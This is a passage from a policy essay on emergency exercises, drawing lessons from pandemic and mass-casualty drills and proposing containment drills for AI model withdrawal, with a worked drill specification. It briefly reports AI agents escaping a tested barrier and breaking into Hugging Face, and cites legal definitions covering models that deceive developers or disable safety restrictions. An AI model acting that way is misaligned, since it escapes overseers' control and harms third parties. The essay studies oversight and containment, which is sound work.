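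The August exercise found that participants were confused about the disaster law, as participants in earlier events in the series had been. HHS made progress during the four days on coordinating other departments, but the covering letter to the final report says that the government still had to turn that progress into policy.

There was very little time to act on the findings. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October. In the covering letter, dated 9 December, HHS asked recipients to work through the findings and agree on solutions. The final report is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19. States and hospitals may have improved their own plans that autumn, but the largest remedies required money from Congress or years of building factories.

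Crimson Contagion was a good forecast. Congress's first emergency funding for Covid-19, worth $8.3 billion, became law on 6 March 2020, more than six weeks after the first US case. Later that month, FEMA took over from HHS as coordinator of the federal response. These events support the exercise's diagnosis, but they don't show that holding it improved the response. Almost no government could have corrected these faults in a few weeks, so it would also be unfair to call the exercise a failure of follow-up.

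HHS restricted the report to people who needed to know its contents, and released it in September 2020 after a freedom of information request. A mask manufacturer or a hospital outside the exercise could have used the report's warning about supplies much earlier.

### Cygnus's findings had more than three years

The British government had time to act on the findings of Exercise Cygnus. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry traced what happened after the exercise.

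A committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 but did not mention that conclusion. It agreed to consider whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home, different kinds of pandemic, and more radical ways to control transmission. In March officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work, but the board's work plan included none of these subjects. The committee never met again.

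The board was short of staff by August 2017. It missed its first deadline of early 2018 and extended it by a year. Then the government moved officials to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Its next meeting after November 2019 was on 23 January 2020.

In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Officials had completed at most eight before the pandemic, since they could have finished some between January and June. The board had prepared a draft emergency law and done some work on managing large numbers of deaths. It had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care, or revised the 2011 national pandemic strategy.

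Scotland did better, but eight of the 22 recommendations were still incomplete when the Covid-19 pandemic began. Those eight included some of the most important, such as fitting protective equipment and expanding social care. Counting completed recommendations can therefore make a government look readier than it is.

Yellowhammer was only one cause, and the Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline without it. Former ministers pointed out that Yellowhammer left the government with about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy and a better understanding of supply chains. The Inquiry accepted some benefits but saw a system that could prepare for one emergency only by stopping work on another.

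The exercise may have done some harm by reassuring people. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he was reassured to hear about Cygnus and the board because he believed a structure with resources was dealing with the problem. A minister who had heard of neither might have asked more questions. Many of the people who would have to act on the results did not see them. Only eight of 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Cygnus, and the Local Government Association obtained the report in 2020 through another organisation's legal action.

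Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held in February 2016, was closer to what actually happened. It simulated an outbreak in England of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed quarantine and South Korea's experience with MERS. The exercise produced 12 actions, but nobody assigned them to anyone. The health department never completed two of them, a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation and a briefing on South Korea.

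The Inquiry believes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had held exercises of the kind it now recommends and acted on past lessons. This is a judgement about events that didn't happen, but it is convincing for social care, where Cygnus had identified the exact problem, and less so for testing and tracing, which Cygnus did not rehearse. South Korea was strong in those areas because a real outbreak in 2015 had given it a far stronger reason to spend money than an exercise could.

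The Inquiry recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, followed by a public report within three months and an action plan within six months that sets out who will do what. Unlike the nuclear rules, these deadlines are not enforced by the threat of a shutdown. They depend on the fear of embarrassment, which may be enough to motivate a minister but is probably less effective on a department dealing with a more urgent crisis.

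### Research on whether exercises work

Researchers often sort the effects of training into four levels, known as the Kirkpatrick model: whether participants liked it, whether they learned something, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether results improved. Most research on exercises measures nothing beyond the second level.

*Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of the most realistic type of exercise, in which several organisations send out staff and equipment. Fifteen measured learning and seven asked participants for their reactions. Only one looked at behaviour and outcomes in a real event, a shooting at a Colorado school six months after an exercise. All 20 were observational, meaning that none randomly assigned responders to take part in an exercise or not.

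The pattern is similar for tabletops. In *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026) found 13 studies. Ten measured reactions, ten measured learning, two examined behaviour and three examined results.

The quality of the studies is also a problem. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, assessed 15 studies, and only six gave enough information to satisfy more than half of the quality criteria. They call the effect of exercises on real emergencies an "underdeveloped area of research". Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, reviewed 29 papers and have no doubt that exercises are an excellent tool. But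 they also ask for more rigorous evaluation, and it is hard to see how they can have no doubt if that evaluation is still needed.

The most informative study concerns the bombing of the Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people. Two months earlier, local health staff had held two exercises on very similar attacks. One, Elsa, was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mostly commanders. The other, Socrates, ran in real time, with 187 simulated casualties whom staff had to distribute among hospitals and treat. For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed people who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017, nearly all of them in Manchester.

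Of the 86 people who replied, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. Those who had taken part rated their own training higher (3.61 against 3.06), but the two groups gave almost the same ratings for their own performance in the emergency (4.06 and 3.94) and for command and coordination. The groups differed significantly on only one of 18 measures. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so many comparisons (p = 0.001), but it concerns how prepared people felt.

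The interviews are more favourable. One participant said the exercise had taught them to keep operating theatres free for head injuries, and that this changed their decisions on the night. Others described quicker blood supplies and a new plan for distributing casualties, which hospitals used partly because the Socrates exercise had given them confidence in it. Staff who had not taken part worked beside colleagues who had, and some said they relied on those colleagues. This would narrow the gap between the two groups and might hide a real benefit.

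The study by Skryabina and colleagues gives good reason to think that a recent, realistic exercise can help when the real event closely resembles it. They go too far in calling their results strong objective evidence that exercises improved the response. The survey recorded people's opinions of themselves, respondents chose whether to reply, and several of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had helped to test the casualty plan in the exercises.

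It also suggests that practising the actual steps was more useful than discussing them. Among people who had attended Socrates, 24 of 28 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of 13 for the tabletop. The comparison is rough because the groups were small and overlapped, and the tabletop was mainly for commanders. Most AI exercises so far have only involved discussion.

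### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some of these lessons carry over to AI easily because they concern organisations rather than technology. Crimson Contagion showed that a department could be officially in charge and still be unable to direct or pay anyone else. The body a government puts in charge of an AI emergency could have the same problem. Cygnus showed that an exercise can identify problems correctly and its findings can still go unused for more than three years. AI tabletops have already produced four similar lists of missing thresholds, contacts and technical staff, and a fifth would not help much if nobody has been assigned to fix the gaps already identified.

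Exercises in both fields also risk preparing people for the wrong emergency. Britain rehearsed for an influenza pandemic but then faced a coronavirus. A developer that rehearses only a jailbreak may be equally unready for a model that misleads its own operators. Some preparations are useful in either case, such as knowing who may order a shutdown and which customers it would harm.

Nuclear plants are a less exact comparison. A plant stays in one place, so planners can list the schools and hospitals nearby and practise with the same county officials every two years. But people use a frontier model all over the world, often through another company's product, and the developer may not know who they are. Engineers also understand how a reactor can fail and can set thresholds for temperature, pressure and radiation. A model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has measured, and experts may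 disagree about whether it is dangerous, as they did over Fable 5.

The NRC has power over a nuclear plant because the operator needs an NRC licence to run the reactor. The US government had no such licence to withdraw in June 2026 and used export law instead. Without something like a licence, a regulator could still grade a developer's exercise, but a poor grade would have less effect.

Exercise results may also go out of date faster for AI. A two-year cycle suits a reactor that may run for decades, but a developer may replace its best model several times between exercises. Even the 120 days allowed for correcting a serious failure could outlast the model that failed. The time needed to withdraw a model from every cloud platform could change with the next software update, while a rule about who may order the withdrawal could remain valid for years if the company kept its list of names up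 to date.

Containing an AI model is in one respect much easier to rehearse than an evacuation, because the developer can practise on live traffic. It can move 1 per cent of that traffic to an older model on an ordinary afternoon, measure the result and move it back, and it can do this dozens of times a year. A county can't evacuate 100,000 people for practice without disrupting their lives and probably injuring some of them.

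Frequent drills would let AI companies run randomised experiments, which disaster researchers can rarely do. Suppose a company has 20 on-call teams and has ten of them, chosen at random, practise a shutdown every month. In the following quarter, it sends all 20 an unannounced alert and times how long each takes to stop a test model. If the practised teams take 25 minutes on average and the others take 70, the company has better evidence about the value of its drills than hospitals have gathered about theirs in decades.

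## Should regulators require containment drills?

No AI law in California, New York, the European Union or China requires developers to practise withdrawing a model, though a developer could do so dozens of times a year. These laws mostly require companies to write plans and report incidents. The main US bill on shutdowns would require a working off switch but would not require anyone to test it.

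### What the laws require

| Law | Incident plan | Deadline for reporting | Power to order withdrawal | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, published | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, published | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same circumstances | No | No |
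| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Safety framework before release | 2 days for the worst infrastructure failures, longer for other harms | Yes | No |
| China's rules on generative AI | Recommended | Reports required | Yes | Not for AI models |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill | No, but a shutdown capability | 15 days | Yes | No |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, each company must publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company can therefore make a voluntary drill legally binding by promising it in the framework, and can end that duty by publishing a new version with a justification.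 If OpenAI had still been promising yearly drills in 2026 and had included that promise in its framework, California could have enforced it until OpenAI removed it.

California's frontier AI law does not require developers to be able to switch a model off. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, lists the lack of a "kill switch requirement" or a rigid testing regime among the law's differences from a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed.

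California's 15-day reporting deadline helps officials learn from an incident more than contain one. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July 2026. A report due 15 days later would have been due on 4 August, six days after staff shut down the last known version of the model. The law may not have covered the break-in. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the published accounts of the break-in mention none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

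New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk explains that both laws require developers to publish frameworks that address critical safety incidents. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework.

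New York's law also creates an office, funded by fees on developers, to enforce the law and write regulations. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this as an advance on California. The office may be the most direct way to require drills in the United States, since it could try to specify how a developer must show that its incident plan works. Nobody has tested whether the statute allows that.

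The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to show compliance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the Code with Chinese and American rules. The Code gives providers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. EU officials therefore have a power that US officials had to improvise from export law in June 2026, but neither EU officials nor providers are required to rehearse a restriction, withdrawal or recall.

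Zhang and colleagues report that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September for generative AI services define four levels of severity and describe a response from preparation to recovery, but they are not binding. Binding measures from 2023 require many providers to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Article 21 of those measures lets regulators suspend the service of a provider that commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one.

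China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure, such as large banks and power companies, to hold regular drills for cyber incidents. But a bank could meet that requirement by rehearsing its response to an attack on its payment system and never practise working without an AI model.

### The "kill switch" bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI told the public about the break-in. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill would cover developers of the most powerful AI systems. Congress had not agreed on any federal framework for AI at the time, according to *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026).

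The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would work through CISA, the agency that ran the 2024 exercises. CISA's parent department would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its functions, or moving customers to an earlier version. A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a required capability and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

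After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's files and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical records. This is an improvement on June, when nobody published when the last copy of Fable 5 was switched off. But the bill requires this check only after an order, so outsiders might not find out whether a company's switch works until an emergency.

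The bill makes this gap worse by excusing a company that corrects a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is fair to a company that finds a fault in a drill and fixes it, but a company that never tests its switch never discovers the defect, so its 30 days never begin. Congress could close the gap with a short amendment requiring each company to demonstrate every year that its switch works.

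Under the bill, the department could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as unintended conduct by a model that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of economic damage. Officials probably couldn't have used the bill against Fable 5 in June, because the public evidence shows no harm on that scale. In an article promoting the bill, Lieu describes a power to act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", which is broader than the bill's text.

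The threshold for loss of control is very low. The definition covers a model that, outside structured testing, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, including by altering a safety restriction without permission. A coding agent that disabled a warning to finish its task might qualify. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and reached a company outside it, so lawyers could dispute whether the testing exclusion applied.

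In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, proposes a broader role for the government. Before releasing a frontier model, developers would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose certain threats. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency would coordinate emergency containment if necessary, investigate the cause, and require all relevant developers to fix similar weaknesses.

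The scheme does not list drills among its parts, although its definition of an incident could easily include a failed one. Suppose a developer claims in its case that it can withdraw a model within an hour, then takes five hours in a drill. The result weakens the claim, so the developer must report it. The agency would learn about failed drills without a separate rule, but developers would have a reason not to hold drills.

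### How many countries have held AI exercises

Few governments have much experience to draw on in writing such a rule. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), published in November by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, compared 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. Its questions included whether each country had held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, and whether it had joined a multinational one. The published charts show grades for groups of questions, so they don't show how many countries have held exercises.

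About 40 per cent of the countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for responding to AI incidents. This is weak evidence that they rehearse, because a country can earn the top grade without holding an exercise if it has a plan and coordination between agencies, has handled a real incident, and has reviewed its response.

The grade for cross-border cooperation is more informative because its top two levels require participation in a multinational exercise. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries, or at most seven, reached those levels. A few others may have joined an exercise but lacked the agreements or joint warnings that those levels also require. The exercises did not have to involve containing a model, since a drill about hackers who use AI would seem to count.

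Qiao and colleagues recommend joint exercises and suggest learning from public health, where the World Health Organization ran a multinational exercise, Polaris II, in April 2026. They found that only about a fifth of countries had stable arrangements for controlling deployment, which includes suspending, withdrawing and rolling back models. Most of the other countries would have to decide who may restrict a model before they could rehearse doing so.

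### Whether untried plans fail

The argument for compulsory drills depends on four claims:

1. Untried plans fail in ways that nobody can see on paper.
2. Companies and agencies will not hold joint drills and publish the results unless someone makes them.
3. A regulator can set a realistic scenario and measure the outcome.
4. The benefits exceed the costs.

Lieu supports the first claim, writing that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". There is some evidence for this from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out even though the company had tested the barrier around them. It then took ten days to find and shut down the last known version of the model.

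Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 is evidence against requiring drills. The company removed the model from use worldwide within five hours of a written order, without having rehearsed it. Developers also routinely retire old models, which involves many of the same steps. In February 2024, Google imposed a narrower restriction by pausing Gemini's ability to generate images of people, an example that Zhang and colleagues cite. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that companies already know how to withdraw or restrict a model.

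A drill that practised only a full shutdown on a developer's own servers would be of little use. That was the easy part of the June emergency, and I doubt drills would make it much faster. Anthropic could not carry out the narrower restriction that the government had ordered, and nobody had settled how much evidence justified an order. These failures are a good reason to rehearse partial restrictions, withdrawal from other companies' clouds, and the decision to issue an order.

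### The record of voluntary promises

Companies have often failed to keep promises that were much easier than running a joint drill. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies signed safety commitments that included publishing a safety framework, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight had not done so. They also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. OpenAI and Anthropic have both withdrawn promises about drills or pauses. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that not all developers' voluntary reporting was consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public.

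Companies cooperate when it suits them. Many joined CISA's exercises voluntarily, and six large ones have agreed to share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI says it still runs preparedness exercises. The record better supports the claim that companies will not publish timed results that might embarrass them than the claim that they will not rehearse at all.

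Developers also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a published weakness can help an attacker. Lawmakers have accepted this reason in California, which lets developers redact details that would endanger their security, and in the Kill Switch bill, which would exempt companies' submissions from freedom of information laws.

A regulator could address most of this concern by publishing the results of drills but not the methods. Knowing that a company stopped 98 per cent of traffic in four hours would give an attacker little help. An attacker could use a slow time to estimate how long an operation might last, so the regulator could delay publishing it until the company had fixed the fault and repeated the drill.

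### Making the test realistic

A company could easily stage a drill for show by scheduling it for a Tuesday morning, putting its best engineers on duty, withdrawing a model that hardly anyone uses, and starting the clock when the order arrives. Jonas Schuett, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, argues that the high cost of pausing development gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially with their own safety rules, and the same incentive would apply to drills.

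The regulator can make drills harder to game by choosing the scenario and the date, and by having its own testers check whether they can still reach the model. If it fines companies for slow decisions, however, they may tell junior staff to shut the model down at every alert, which would produce fast drill times but needless outages for customers. Some scenarios should therefore be false alarms, in which the right response is to investigate and leave the model running, so that a team that always shuts it down would fail them.

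A precise, fixed standard could also become outdated. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, has argued with two colleagues that bureaucratic regulators are inherently limited in responding to rapid technological change, according to Zhang and colleagues. But a vague standard leaves companies unsure what it requires. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wrote that the original RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports.

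The regulator could specify exactly what companies measure and let them choose their containment methods. The time between an alert and a restriction will mean the same thing for next year's models, even if companies restrict them quite differently. A maximum time is harder to justify now because nobody has published enough results to show what is achievable. The regulator could collect results for two years before setting a maximum.

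### Costs and who would bear them

An invented calculation shows how large the benefit would have to be. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on drills, has a 5 per cent chance each year of an emergency that requires containment, and acts five hours faster because it has practised. The drills pay for themselves if

harm prevented per hour > $2 million ÷ (0.05 × 5) = $8 million.

One of the Kill Switch bill's triggers includes $100 million of damage. If an emergency did that much damage over 12 hours, the harm would be about $8.3 million an hour, and the drills would only just be worthwhile. If the yearly chance of an emergency were 1 per cent, the harm would have to exceed $40 million an hour to justify them. The economic case depends mostly on rare and very severe emergencies, and on the five hours that drills are assumed to save, which nobody has measured.

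Expert opinion offers modest support for requiring drills. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists and industry leaders to rank ways of improving AI security. Frameworks and playbooks for responding to incidents came third for cost-effectiveness, though they were not among the ten most important priorities. However, a company can have a playbook without practising it, and the ranking did not cover whether any measure should be compulsory. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services.

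Zhang and colleagues are more interested in preventing emergencies than in limiting the damage afterwards, which they compare to focusing on fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. Few people would give up either, and Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that companies, cloud providers and agencies run regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents. But a bad drill programme could take a company's safety engineers away from work that makes emergencies less likely.

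The burden would be heaviest for small firms. The $2 million in the example is 0.4 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 10 per cent for one that takes in $20 million. SB 53's main duties and the Kill Switch bill both use a revenue threshold of $500 million, though the bill counts only revenue from the AI systems it covers. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but warned that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future. A regulator could exempt small firms for now but require a simpler drill from any that has a dangerous model. Half a day might be enough if the model runs on only one cloud platform.

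Drills do nothing about downloaded copies of open-weight models, which O'Brien and colleagues left out of their framework. Lieu argues in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that closed models are already causing harm, citing their unauthorised hacking of other companies. This supports the case for drills for incidents like the one in July, when the developer controlled the agents, but the argument is weaker when criminals can switch to an equally capable open-weight model. Regulators could extend drills to cloud companies by planting a harmless copy of a model on rented machines and asking the host to find and stop it, but these drills would not cover models run on private hardware.

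### The danger of a switch that works too well

A government that knows it can switch off a model quickly may be more willing to do so for bad reasons. Rozenshtein and Representative Gregory Meeks raised concerns about the process behind the June order, which rested on a private letter. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* made a related complaint about the authority the original New York bill gave state officials, although it was not about shutdown orders.

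The Kill Switch bill gives companies some protection. An order must be proportionate to the incident, the department must explain it to Congress, and a company can challenge it in a federal appeals court. A company also has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department then has five days to reply, and if it doesn't reply, the request is denied. But the order stays in force throughout, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the company received an answer.

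A legislature can require drills without giving anyone a new power to order shutdowns. California could do this by adding rehearsals to the subjects that a framework must cover. Drills might also make officials less likely to order a company to cut off every user, because they would know that it can restrict a model to a list of hospitals and security teams. This does not fully answer the objection, because a rehearsed partial restriction also makes it easier for a government to cut off its critics. The law therefore needs to limit the reasons for an order as well as its scope.

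### Comparing four kinds of requirement

| Requirement | What the regulator would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose their voluntary drills | Who practises, how often, and whether on real systems | A company can truthfully report that it held none |
| Companies hold timed drills | How long restriction and confirmation take on each platform | Staff may know the date and prepare for it |
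| Companies and government hold joint exercises | Whether an official order reaches the right people in a form they can follow | Officials are both participants and judges |
| The regulator runs unannounced tests | How the people on duty detect a problem and decide what to do | A mistake could cut off real customers |

Disclosure would be a reasonable first step. It would require very little of developers, and SB 53 already prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks. But disclosure would produce useful figures only from companies that chose to measure themselves.

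A joint exercise before June could have shown officials that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, in time for them to write a different order. Someone outside the participating agency should write the report on such an exercise, since the agency's own order may be the problem.

Unannounced tests come closest to a real emergency, but once staff are used to surprise shutdown orders, an attacker could exploit this by sending a forged one. Regulators could begin with simulated alerts and telephone calls, which do not affect live systems. Some of the calls should come from an impostor, to test whether staff verify an order before obeying it.

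Regulators have the strongest case for requiring timed drills at the largest developers, with cloud companies taking part and the regulator's testers recording the measurements. Nearly every exercise so far has lacked these measurements, and the drills would provide them with little risk to customers and without any new power to shut down models. A joint exercise every year or two could then test how well companies and government work together. The evidence does not yet support fining companies for slow results.

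### An illustrative drill specification

The numbers in this example of a drill requirement are invented. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to any cloud company that resells their models. Each developer would hold two drills a year. The regulator would choose the dates and tell developers in advance only the two-week window in which each drill would fall.

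The developer would first place a drill model on every platform that sells its main model. The drill model would be a copy of the main model under a different name, open only to test accounts, so that staff could withdraw it without affecting customers. Testers working for the regulator would send it harmless requests through each platform throughout the drill. They would then plant a sign of danger in the developer's monitoring system and start timing the developer's response.

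Staff would have to judge whether the danger was real. In one scenario out of four, it would be a false alarm. If it was real, they would first restrict the drill model to 50 accounts representing hospitals and other essential users, and later withdraw it completely. The testers would record:

- **Time to decision:** from the planted sign until an authorised person orders a restriction.
- **Time to restriction:** from that order until each platform refuses requests from accounts that should have lost access.
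- **Share of traffic stopped:** the proportion of the main model's normal traffic that the same steps would have stopped, at set intervals after the order.
- **Wrongly blocked accounts:** how many of the 50 essential users lost service during the partial restriction.

To estimate the share of traffic stopped, the testers would weight each platform by its share of the main model's normal traffic:

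share stopped = sum over platforms of (platform's share of traffic × fraction of test requests refused).

The cloud companies would have to give the regulator their traffic figures directly, because the developer may not have them. The testers would also need to send enough requests to trust the result. If a platform refuses all 300 test requests, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it would let through no more than 1 per cent, provided the requests cover all its regions and account types evenly.

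Suppose the main model normally handles a million requests an hour, and the testers follow the partial restriction for six hours after the order. For simplicity, this example ignores the small amount of traffic from the essential users.

| Platform | Share of normal traffic | Time from order to restriction | Requests answered after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 70% | 12 minutes | 140,000 |
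| Cloud company A | 20% | 90 minutes | 300,000 |
| Cloud company B | 8% | 4 hours | 320,000 |
| Cloud company C | 2% | Not restricted within 6 hours | 120,000 |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had restricted its own service in 12 minutes. That would stop 70 per cent of traffic, with the total rising to 90 per cent after an hour and a half and 98 per cent after four hours. But the three cloud companies, which carry 30 per cent of the traffic, would account for 84 per cent of the 880,000 requests answered after the order. If the decision to give the order had taken three hours, the model would have answered another 3 million requests in that time.

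The developer and the cloud companies would send the regulator a full report within 30 days. They would then fix the faults, starting with company C's failure, and repeat the parts of the drill that had gone wrong. The regulator would publish the times and percentages after the repeat. For the first two years it would penalise companies for skipping a drill or falsifying the results, but not for being slow.

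A drill model carries too little traffic to show whether an older version could handle all customers at once, so the developer would have to test rolling back separately, on live traffic.
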